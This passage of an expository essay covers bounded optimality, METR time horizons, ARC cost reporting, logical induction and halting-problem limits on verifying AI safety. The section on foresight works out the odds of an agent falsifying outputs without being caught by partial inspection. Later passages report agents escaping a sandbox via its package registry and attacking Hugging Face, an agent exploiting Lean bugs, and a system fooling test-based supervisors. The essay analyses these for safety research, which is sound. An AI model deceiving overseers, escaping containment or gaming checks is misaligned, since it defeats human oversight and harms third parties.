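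The test excludes environments in which one early action can permanently ruin the agent's prospects, such as Hutter's pair of worlds with opposite outcomes. This makes scores fairer, since luck with the first move no longer decides them. But it also means the test doesn't measure caution about irreversible mistakes, which many people would want a test of real machines to cover. The score still depends on which universal machine defines complexity and on how quickly the test raises the time allowed.

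Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), which has no examiner with a clock. The agent is a string of at most l bits that someone places in a world, and the world's own laws then run it. They can also slow it down or overwrite it. The best agent is

π* = the string π of at most l bits that maximises V(π),

where V(π) is the expected utility of the world's future if it starts with π inside. A separate charge for time is unnecessary here, because the world carries on while the agent thinks. Of all these definitions it leaves out the least of a real machine's situation, but nobody could use it as a test. Someone has to supply the probabilities of different worlds and the utility of different futures, and with a universal prior over worlds V is uncomputable.

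### Bounded rationality and bounded optimality

Herbert Simon had raised the problem in economics long before. Standard models assumed perfectly rational buyers and firms, but real ones have limited time and ability to deliberate. Simon proposed studying bounded rationality and worked mainly on "satisficing", in which an agent deliberates until it finds an option that meets a preset standard. Someone selling a house, for example, might take the first offer above a certain price without working out the best time to sell. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian accept satisficing as a description of how real agents behave but find in it no general method for designing good ones.

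Another proposal, by the statistician I. J. Good, was to maximise expected utility after subtracting the cost of deliberation. The difficulty is that finding the best way to deliberate takes computation too, often more than the original decision. Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by choosing among programs instead of among actions or trains of thought. Let M be a machine, L_M the set of programs it can run, **E** a set of environments with stated probabilities, and V(l, M, **E**) the expected utility when M runs program l. A bounded-optimal program is then

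l_opt = the l in L_M that maximises V(l, M, **E**).

A perfectly rational agent is the rule f that maximises V(f, **E**) among all rules for turning observations into actions, whether or not any machine could follow them in time. In this framework, the environment keeps changing while the program computes, and the machine may do nothing at a step if the program has not reached a decision. Many computable rules are therefore not feasible on M, because no program running on M produces the right actions by the time they are due.

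In tournament chess, a program that searches every line to the end of the game finds the best move but loses on time. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold any one of 2^(2²⁶) different programs. At least one of them has the best expected result against a given set of opponents, so some program the machine can run always meets the definition, though Russell and Subramanian do not yet identify it.

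They find the best program in some much simpler cases, where the machine has a list of decision procedures with known running times and expected rewards. With a fixed deadline, it should run the best procedure that finishes in time. If each second of computing reduces the reward by c, it should run the procedure with the highest expected reward minus c times its running time. Their example with an uncertain deadline has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and the machine then uses the best answer it has. Running all three in order has an expected reward of 0.25, as does running the middle one alone. Running the slowest alone gives only 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. On a machine twice as fast, the slowest alone gives 0.455 and the middle one 0.375, so the best single procedure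 depends on the machine's speed.

The best program for a real machine may look nothing like an ideal agent cut short. An exhaustive chess program stopped after three minutes has almost certainly not reached the position on the board, so its move is little better than a guess. A program that counts the pieces and looks a few moves ahead will beat it, although counting pieces plays no part in perfect play. Russell and Subramanian believe, but say they cannot prove, that designs that are right given unlimited time may be poor starting points for designing bounded-optimal ones. If so, Wyeth's hope of understanding real systems as approximations to AIXI looks less promising. But chess also gives Wyeth some support, because strong chess programs resemble a full search that stops early and uses an estimate in place of the part it can't reach.

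Limits can also change how agents treat one another. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If two unbounded players know the number of rounds, defecting every time is the only equilibrium, because neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has a reason to in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that a mostly cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is a simple machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. This limit is tighter than it may seem, because a computer with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states. The theorem therefore does not guarantee cooperation between ordinary computers in games of ordinary length.

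Bounded optimality counts the computation needed to run a program but not the computation needed to find it, and no designer could search exhaustively through 2^(2²⁶) candidates. Which program is optimal also depends on the exact machine. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program has this property if, when run on a machine that is faster by some constant factor, it can match the best program for the original machine on hard enough tasks.

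### Time horizons and cost per task

Evaluators can measure what existing AI systems do within a budget, though they cannot search for the best program. The best-known such measure is the 50% time horizon from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which a system is expected to succeed half the time. METR pays professionals to attempt each task, averages the times of their successful attempts, and fits a curve p(t) for the system's chance of success on tasks that take people time t. The horizon is the t at which p(t) = 0.5.

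METR measured a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. By May 2026, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Horizons doubled every four months on METR's original chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

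A two-hour horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the system works. METR reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but it does not publish their exact times because these vary with the provider and the set-up. Each run has a limit on time and on tokens, the pieces of text a model processes. The horizon therefore limits the agent's computation but does not penalize heavier use within those limits. An exhaustive search would exceed them and fail, as it should, but two systems that solve the same tasks within the limits get the same horizon even if one uses a hundred times as much computation.

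Human time, used here to measure difficulty, is an uneven measure. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, then climbs steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is thus a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. For 29% of the tasks, the human time is a value supplied by an expert rather than the average of timed attempts.

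The growth rate looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

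It is less clear how far these results extend beyond checkable software tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% reliability with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and finds the benchmark-based figures 33 and 41 times as long. Naam projected the benchmark-based figures onto METR's scale from another index, so the gap is better evidence against applying the trend to messy everyday work than against METR's own measurements.

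ARC Prize, which runs a series of puzzle tests for AI, reports the computing cost of each result. On its first test, systems see a few pairs of coloured grids, infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. When OpenAI's o3 took this test in late 2024, it scored 75.7% in a cheaper configuration and 87.5% in a much more expensive one. In response, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* made efficiency a required part of every reported result, with cost as a first approximation. About a year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per task, compared with about $4,500 for o3.

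ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost per task and shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. ARC Prize's stated reason is that true intelligence includes solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources", which directly contradicts Legg and Hutter. Entrants in its Kaggle competition get $50 of computing for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the top score in the 2025 contest was 24% on the harder second test, at 20 cents per task.

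Keeping score and cost separate avoids the problem of hyperactive agents, since a cheap system that guesses at random appears at the bottom of the chart. But the chart often doesn't show which system is better. If one scores 60% for a dollar and another scores 80% for fifty dollars, the choice depends on how much a correct answer is worth.

Dollars are also an imperfect unit of computation. A provider can halve its prices without changing the model, and cheaper chips lower the cost of running a program that takes the same number of steps. Cost per task also leaves out training. A developer can spend heavily in advance to make each answer cheap. In the extreme case, a huge lookup table like Ned Block's could score highly at almost no cost per answer.

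## Probability for reasoners who cannot compute everything

An agent with limited computing time has to decide how strongly to believe each possible answer to questions it has not finished working out. Ordinary probability theory does not help, because it assumes that reasoners have already finished every calculation. Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience.

### Why an ideal reasoner never needs to think

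If A implies B, probability theory requires that Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) applies this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, arithmetic proves it, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner who obeys the rule must be at least as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2. By the same argument, every theorem gets probability 1, and every statement that arithmetic refutes gets 0. New evidence never changes a probability of 0 or 1, so such a reasoner learns nothing about these statements by thinking longer.

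Real reasoners face logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that already follow from what they know. Nobody has computed digit number 10¹⁰⁰ of π, so a sensible person gives each of the ten possibilities a probability of 1/10 until somebody does. Among a thousand such digits, about a hundred should be 7s, so a ticket that pays $1 if a given digit is a 7 is worth about 10 cents to anyone who can't compute it. Thinking can resolve this kind of uncertainty, but not uncertainty about a coin that someone has tossed out of sight.

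### The proofs of 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given number can stray from a standard estimate. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues used it as an example of a conjecture with a good deal of evidence but no proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians announced the next day that several proof checkers had accepted it.

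An omniscient reasoner who accepted the usual axioms would have been certain of the hypothesis in 1859 and would have learned nothing that weekend. Mathematicians learned a great deal, even though the axioms hadn't changed and nobody had made a new observation of the world. A well-supported conjecture became a theorem, and results they had proved only by assuming the hypothesis now hold without that assumption.

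They still lack an explanation. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages. Romero (2026) concludes in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that we know the hypothesis is true but not how or why. Probability theory cannot represent this state of knowledge either, because an ideal reasoner sees every consequence of every line at once.

OpenAI had announced a solution to another famous problem in September, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that the company wrote out its results fully in Lean. John D. Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) cites an old rule of thumb that writing out one page of an undergraduate textbook this way takes 40 hours. Cook supposes that a research paper takes 20 times as much effort, which gives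 132,800 person-hours for OpenAI's 166 pages. OpenAI took 17 hours. The factor of 20 is a guess, and the comparison sets human labour against elapsed machine time, but even at the textbook rate the job would have taken 6,640 person-hours. How much a reasoner can be certain of, given the same axioms, therefore depends heavily on how much time and effort computation takes.

### Relaxing the rules

The traditional defence of the probability rules is the Dutch book argument, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s. Someone whose probabilities break the rules will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose a mathematician sells, for 95 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the Riemann hypothesis is true. A buyer who has already proved it is certain to gain 5 cents. By de Finetti's standard the seller is irrational, but her only mistake was to compute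 less than the buyer. Ellery Eells made this objection in 1990, and I. J. Good had recognised the underlying problem by 1950.

In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed a weaker rule, under which a reasoner has to respect an implication only once she has established it. She may then give 1/10 to each possible digit, but she may also give 9/10 to a 7 for no reason, because the rule does not constrain her probabilities until she has a proof.

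In 1964, Haim Gaifman defined what it means for probabilities over logical sentences to be fully consistent, as those of a reasoner with unlimited time should be. In 2004, he required reasoners with limited time to be consistent only within a restricted set of sentences and deductions they can handle. This is closer to how people reason, though the probability of a claim can change when the set does.

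If a general law such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" is true, another of Gaifman's conditions requires a reasoner's belief in it to approach certainty as she checks more and more cases. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can satisfy this condition for all such laws and also become fully consistent in the limit, so a computer cannot match the ideal reasoner in every respect even if it runs forever.

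### A market in mathematical claims

Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction, a theory that keeps the idea of the Dutch book but limits the bookmaker's computing power. They imagine a market that sells shares in mathematical sentences. A share in a sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and its price on day n, Pₙ(φ), is the reasoner's probability for φ on that day.

A slow deductive process runs alongside the market and publishes a growing list Dₙ of proved sentences. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner must set good prices before the proofs appear.

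The bookmakers are traders, programs that produce a list of purchases and sales each day. A trader's running time on day n must not exceed some fixed polynomial in n, so it can grow from day to day, but not exponentially. One simple trader compares the prices of φ and "not not φ", buys the cheaper one and sells the other.

To value a trader's holdings on day n, consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that does not contradict Dₙ by simple logic. Each labelling W gives the holdings a value. The trader exploits the market if the set

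{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W consistent with Dₙ }

has a lower bound but no upper bound, where Tᵢ stands for the trades of day i. In other words, its possible losses are limited and its possible gains are not.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 and gains 50 cents every day from then on, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. If arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone, ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 and are worth at least $10 once the proof of "φ or ψ" appears.

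A market meets the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. *Logical Induction* calls such a market a logical inductor. The choice of polynomial time is convenient but not essential, as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) also notes. A tighter limit on the traders, such as n² steps, would allow a faster algorithm with cruder beliefs.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

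Garrabrant and colleagues build a computable market that meets the criterion, even though there are infinitely many traders and they react to the prices. The construction has four steps.

The construction first lists all the traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. A program that hasn't produced a valid set of trades by its limit makes no trades that day. The construction then gives each trader a budget of b dollars and scales down its trades so that it can't lose more than b dollars under any labelling still consistent with Dₙ. It repeats this for b = 1, 2, 3 and so on, since nobody knows in advance how large a loss a successful trader will need to survive.

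The third step combines all these traders into one trading firm. Trader k with budget b gets a weight of 2^(−k−b), much as the universal prior gives less weight to longer programs. Only the first n traders take part on day n, which keeps the calculation finite. The weighted budgets add up to $2, so the members' combined losses can never exceed $2. If any trader could make unlimited gains, the firm would therefore make them too.

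In the last step, the algorithm works out how the firm would trade at each possible set of prices and picks prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. Suppose the firm would buy 3 × (0.8 − p) shares of a sentence at price p, where a negative number means selling. The algorithm sets the price at 80 cents, where the firm buys nothing. If the firm would instead buy 2 − p shares, it would buy at every price from $0 to $1, so the algorithm sets the price at $1, where a purchase can't make money. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist for all the sentences together, provided that the firm's trades change continuously with the prices. The algorithm uses brute-force search to approximate these prices closely enough that the firm can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. The firm's total gain therefore never reaches $1, so no trader in it can exploit the market.

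The theory requires the amount a trader buys or sells to change continuously with the price, because otherwise there may be no price at which trading stops. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If a trader buys it at every price below 50 cents and sells it at every other price, no price stops the trading. A trader that shifts continuously from buying to selling must reach a price at which it does neither.

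### What the criterion guarantees

Many properties of good reasoning follow from the criterion, and most of the proofs describe a trader that would get rich if the property failed. For example, if a program can write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on in polynomial time, then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1, however hard the theorems are to prove. If the price fell below 90 cents infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and make at least 10 cents. The result also covers a very slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, even when no general proof of this exists. For large n, the market's prices on day n give a probability near 1 that the output on input n is one of those three, even if running the program on that input would take until day 2ⁿ.

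Another theorem gives the sensible answer about π. If the traders have no method of selecting digits that finds 7s more or less often than one time in ten, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. Hacking's rule allowed this probability, but here it is the only one that works in the long run. The theorem assumes that polynomial-time traders cannot predict the digits, which seems likely for sufficiently remote digits but is unproved.

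The self-trust theorem concerns the market's own later prices. Loosely,

E_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p.

If a conjecture trades at 30 cents today, its price conditional on the market later pricing it above 95 cents is still at least about 95 cents, so the market's later prices count as good evidence in its current ones. Gödel's work and later results rule out strong forms of self-trust for systems that rely on formal proof alone. Logical inductors avoid the usual paradoxes by staying slightly uncertain about their own prices. For example, if a sentence is true exactly when its price on day n is below 80 cents, the price settles so close to 80 cents that no polynomial-time trader can profit from predicting whether it will be above or below.

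This theorem covers one procedure's later beliefs about mathematics. It doesn't imply that an AI system could trust a successor with a different design or different goals.

### How long the guarantees take

These results describe what happens as n goes to infinity, and none gives a useful date by which the prices will be good. Changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether a market meets the criterion, so a market that priced every sentence at 50 cents for the first 10¹⁰⁰ days could still qualify. Two logical inductors could also disagree about the Riemann hypothesis for as long as it remains unproved. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) models fair bets on unproved statements in a related way. It finds a similar subjectivity in "semi-rigorous proofs", which Doron Zeilberger proposed accepting for results that are probably but not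 certainly true.

The algorithm is computable but too slow to use in practice. If the firm trades in 100 sentences and prices are whole numbers of cents, there are more than 10²⁰⁰ possible price lists, and testing each one can require checking 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of true and false. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their account as theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical. They also note that the algorithm doesn't select which questions to work on, so an agent using it cannot focus on an urgent one.

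The theory still shows that a reasoner can reason consistently about probability without being omniscient. It gives much weaker support to claims about what a particular machine will believe at a particular time.

### Decisions without omniscience

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends this approach from beliefs to choices. In one example, an agent chooses between a sure 0.6 and the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Under standard decision theory, the agent should compute the digit and then choose. If the agent can't compute it, the obvious choice is the sure 0.6, and a theory of bounded rationality should explain why.

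Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it picks an option, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, for instance all those that run within a certain time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. Two conditions define a boundedly rational inductive agent:

1. In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
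2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the sum of (reward − promise) over those tests falls without limit.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure amount x and a remote binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the sure amount and promises exactly x. Because this promise always holds, the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis, and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable to the agent, they average 0.5, so after a thousand tests this hypothesis has earned about 10 more than it promised. The same argument works for any promise below 0.5, which pushes the agent's estimate up to at least 0.5. The first condition requires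 the agent to earn what it estimates, so it must take the sure amount nearly always when x is above 0.5 and the digit nearly always when x is below 0.5.

The theory also handles a case in which omniscience leads to a contradiction. Option A pays 0.5. Option B pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses A in this situation, and 0 otherwise. No omniscient agent can always take the better option here, because it would know its own choice in advance. If it knew it would choose A, B would be worth 1 and it would choose B. If it knew it would choose B, B would be worth 0 and it would choose A. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take A nearly every time and to expect 0.5.

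Oesterheld and colleagues study games between agents that model each other. They show that two of their agents can settle into any correlated pattern of play that gives each at least what it could guarantee on its own. These patterns include cooperation in a one-shot Prisoners' Dilemma, but also many other outcomes, so the theorem does not predict which one will occur.

These guarantees are asymptotic too. Unlike bounded optimality, the theory doesn't identify the best use of ten hours on a given computer, and Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could do this for every problem. The agent also considers only the immediate reward and learns through repeated trials. This may fail when a decision can't be undone, such as the first move in Hutter's pair of worlds with opposite outcomes, because the agent can't recover from a wrong first try.

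### Foresight in arguments about AI

Even a very intelligent agent may not have time to work out every consequence of its plans, but arguments about advanced AI often assume that a sufficiently intelligent agent foresees them all. Some people infer from this that such an agent would deceive its overseers only when it was sure to succeed, which makes AI look more dangerous, while others infer that it would never break one of its rules by accident, which makes AI look safer.

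A bounded agent can foresee only what it has worked out by the time it must act and what it can extrapolate from learned patterns. Suppose overseers inspect a tenth of an agent's outputs, chosen by a published program that takes a week to run, and the agent must act today. An omniscient agent would know which outputs it could falsify without being inspected. A bounded agent, if it has no shortcut, can only assign each output a 10% chance of inspection, and if it falsifies 20 outputs, the chance that none are inspected is about 12%. The same limit undermines the claim of safety, because an agent forbidden to leak data may run code without having worked out that the code leaks.

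How much protection such a scheme offers depends on how quickly the agent can compute the answer. A machine that can run the program in an hour has the answer in time. Calling an agent "bounded" doesn't establish that any particular fact is beyond it. The Riemann hypothesis was a stock example of logical uncertainty in 2016, and it was proved ten years later.

Many arguments that an agent would be dangerous also don't require it to be omniscient. The agent may only need to foresee more than the people overseeing it, as the ticket buyer with the proof knew one theorem more than the seller. The dispute is then about how much more the agent foresees, and on which questions. Logical induction can't settle that. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory gives no upper limits on what a bounded reasoner can do and no effective estimates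 of the computation it needs for various tasks.

Another premise is that agents who can read each other's source code can predict each other exactly. This can fail because two bounded agents may not have time to run each other's programs. The choice between options A and B shows that even a single agent can fail to predict itself exactly.

Dropping the assumption that an agent is logically omniscient can also strengthen an argument that it would be dangerous. A bounded agent can make better plans with more hardware, so it has a reason to acquire it. An agent that already knew every logical consequence of its knowledge would have no use for more computing power to think with.

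## Arguments from the halting problem

Developers might want to prove that a powerful AI system will do no harm before they switch it on. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no method of proving this can work for every system, because such a method would also solve the halting problem. Others have since used similar proofs against self-modifying AI, trustworthy AI and language models that never make things up. Nearly all of these proofs use a diagonal argument, which constructs a case that does the opposite of whatever a given checker or model predicts.

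### The containment theorem

Alfonseca and colleagues model a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world D as input and acts on the world according to its output. Containing R means stopping it whenever it would harm humans and letting it run otherwise. This requires a program Harm(R, D) that always correctly determines whether R will harm humans on input D.

Take any Turing machine T and any input I, and write a program with two steps:

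1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans(), a routine that harms humans and finishes in finite time.

The first step is harmless because a Turing machine working on its tape doesn't affect the outside world, so the program is harmful if and only if T halts on I. If Harm gave the right answer for every program of this kind, it would solve the halting problem, so Harm cannot exist.

This proof does not depend on intelligence. If we replace HarmHumans() with a routine that prints the letter Q, the same steps prove that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program ever prints a Q. Programmers still know of many programs that never print one.

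Alfonseca and colleagues bring superintelligence into the argument with an additional assumption. They reason that R and D are "arbitrarily complex", so R must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, and its inputs must include everything such a machine could run. They also assume that R's language contains HarmHumans(). They conclude that no single algorithm solves every instance of the containment problem.

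This argument requires a machine that does harm or not depending on how an arbitrary computation turns out. The ability to run any program is not enough. For example, a program that simulates any Turing machine it is given and then displays the final tape is universal, and nobody can predict in general whether it will finish. But if it contains no instruction for deleting files, it will never delete one, whatever it simulates.

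Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that Rice's theorem, which Alfonseca and colleagues also use, cannot in general settle whether a trait such as being contained is decidable. The theorem is about the function a program computes, and two programs with the same outputs can behave differently while running. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, avoid this objection by reasoning directly from the halting problem. They need only two assumptions: some program Q breaks the safety rule, and running a simulation before Q neither breaks the rule nor prevents Q from breaking it afterwards. Most rules anyone would care about meet both conditions, so the theorem about arbitrary programs is sound.

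### The reply from Cambridge

A month later, researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk responded to press coverage that had taken the paper to rule out safe AI. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts that no procedure can check every program, but points out that engineers choose which program to build and then study that one. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

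A finite proof can cover infinitely many runs of a program. Kang and Kim describe the usual method, which is to find an invariant, a property that holds at the start, that no step of the program can destroy, and that excludes the bad outcome. Suppose a program controlling a drug pump receives an endless series of requests, each for some number of units, and grants a request only if the total dispensed would stay at or below 100. The total starts at 0, and each step either leaves it unchanged or raises it to at most 100. It therefore never exceeds 100, however long the program runs and whatever requests arrive, even if they come from an AI system that nobody can predict.

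Kang and Kim list four assumptions behind such a proof: the software checking it accepts only valid proofs, the axioms are consistent, the formal definition of safety matches what people mean by safety, and the mathematical model matches the deployed system. The first assumption can fail even in Lean, a proof checker that mathematicians rely on. Lean version 4.34.0 fixed three flaws that AI testing had found, and an OpenAI agent had used one of them to prove a falsehood in two ways. For the drug pump, the fourth assumption is probably the biggest worry, since the proof does not cover a leaking valve.

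Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of the reply. They acknowledge that verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as those used in train scheduling, and that people safely use smartphones that nobody has proved safe. They doubt that either fact helps with superintelligence, because a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change needs a general-purpose programming language and a detailed picture of the world. Their doubt may well be justified, but it is a judgement about engineering and doesn't follow from the halting problem. CSER also accepts that complex programs can be unpredictable in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

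### Agents that write and run code

CSER also rejected the additional assumption, arguing that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. That argument looks weaker now that AI agents routinely write and run new code.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) models an agent as a fixed language model connected to a general-purpose computer. The model requests a program, the computer runs it and returns the output, and the model then makes its next request. In one example, an agent called the "relay" requests a harmless program p on input x and, if p finishes, requests a dangerous program q. The relay is therefore dangerous on x exactly when p halts on x. If p can simulate any Turing machine, no algorithm can determine for every x whether the relay will run q.

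As in the 2021 proof, the program stays fixed and only its input varies. A coding agent acts as a relay if it obeys the instruction "run this script, and when it finishes, delete the database", even though nobody would build the relay on purpose. Studying one particular program therefore does not always avoid the halting problem if that program accepts arbitrary instructions.

Developers can still prove things about another part of the system. The relay requests q at a definite moment, and a filter can inspect the request then without predicting whether p halts. Franco and Gershenson respond that the filter would have to recognise every program that behaves like q, which Rice's theorem rules out. This is true if the filter must let every harmless program through, but the task is much easier if it may refuse some. For example, the filter can run all code on a machine with no connection to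 the database.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that such a gatekeeper can confirm any violation of a "never do this" rule by running the program until the violation occurs, but that no set of rules backed by checkable evidence can clear every safe program. One example program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. It passes tests of up to a million steps, but proving it safe would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture. The gatekeeper can refuse this program, because it needs only a checkable list that contains everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) similarly proposes building whole AI systems from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned.

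Refusing programs makes an agent less useful, because an agent that can't reach the database can't repair it. Pérez-Acle's simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that hard cases are rare unless someone constructs them. This result is more reassuring about careless code than about an AI system trying to get past the gatekeeper.

A sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted programs, works only if every way out passes through its controls. In July 2026, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a sandbox that OpenAI had tested and validated. They got out through its software package registry, which had a restricted connection to the internet. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was relying on tests, and Kang and Kim point out that nobody had proved that the sandbox had no such route.

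### Systems that modify themselves

Even a proof about today's program may not cover tomorrow's, if the program can rewrite itself. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, represents self-modification as a computable rule Φ that turns each program x into its next version Φ(x). He asks whether an algorithm can determine, for every x, whether the step preserves x's status, so that x and Φ(x) are either both safe or both unsafe. He proves that none can under three conditions:

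- A program that never gives any output counts as unsafe, and so does its next version.
- Programs that compute the same function have next versions that compute the same function.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe next version.

Under these conditions, whether the step preserves a program's status depends only on the function the program computes. The step preserves the status of some programs but not others, so Rice's theorem applies.

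Gumbau Mezquita infers that no algorithm can determine whether the next version of a system already known to be safe will also be safe, but his own example is a counterexample. In it, a program is safe if it answers every input, and Φ produces the next version by deleting every answer except the one to input 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe in one step, so anyone who knows that the current version is safe can predict that the next one won't be. The undecidable question is whether the current version is safe.

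The inference does hold for some other rules. Suppose the next version first searches through the old version's answers for a 1, and gives no answers until it finds one. Under this rule, some safe programs have safe successors and others don't, and no algorithm can correctly tell which are which in every case.

He also concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. But suppose that every night an AI system rewrites the code that decides which doses to request from the drug pump, and that it can't alter the code that checks the total. The system's behaviour keeps changing, and the proof that the total never exceeds 100 covers every version. More generally, a system could adopt a new version only after a fixed program had checked a proof that it was safe. The theorem doesn't apply to such a system, because no safe version would have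 an unsafe successor. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality. The system does lose every improvement that it can't prove safe, which for large neural networks could be most of them. How many it would lose depends on how hard the proofs are to find, which the theorem doesn't address.

Having one AI supervise another doesn't help, in his view, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI and would need its own supervisor. Proofs are an exception because finding one, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, may take extraordinary ability, but a much simpler program can check it. He also proves that a system can fool any supervisor that looks only at its behaviour on a finite set of inputs, by behaving well only on those inputs. This is a good reason not to rely on tests alone, but the proof doesn't apply to a supervisor that reads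 the code.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, use a diagonal argument to compare AI systems with people. They define three properties:

- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- A group of people trust the system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system reasons at human level if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

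They prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. Let A be an AI system that examines programs and labels them "well-behaved" if they always halt. The proof uses a program G that does the following:

1. Run A on G's own text.
2. If A outputs "well-behaved", loop forever.
3. Otherwise, return 0.

If A outputs "well-behaved", G never halts, so A's output is false. An accurate A must therefore output something else, and G then returns 0 and halts. So G is well-behaved, and people who trust A can prove it in a few lines, but A can never output that answer. This version assumes that A always halts and uses no randomness. The full proof needs neither assumption, because G examines a written record of a run of A instead of running A.

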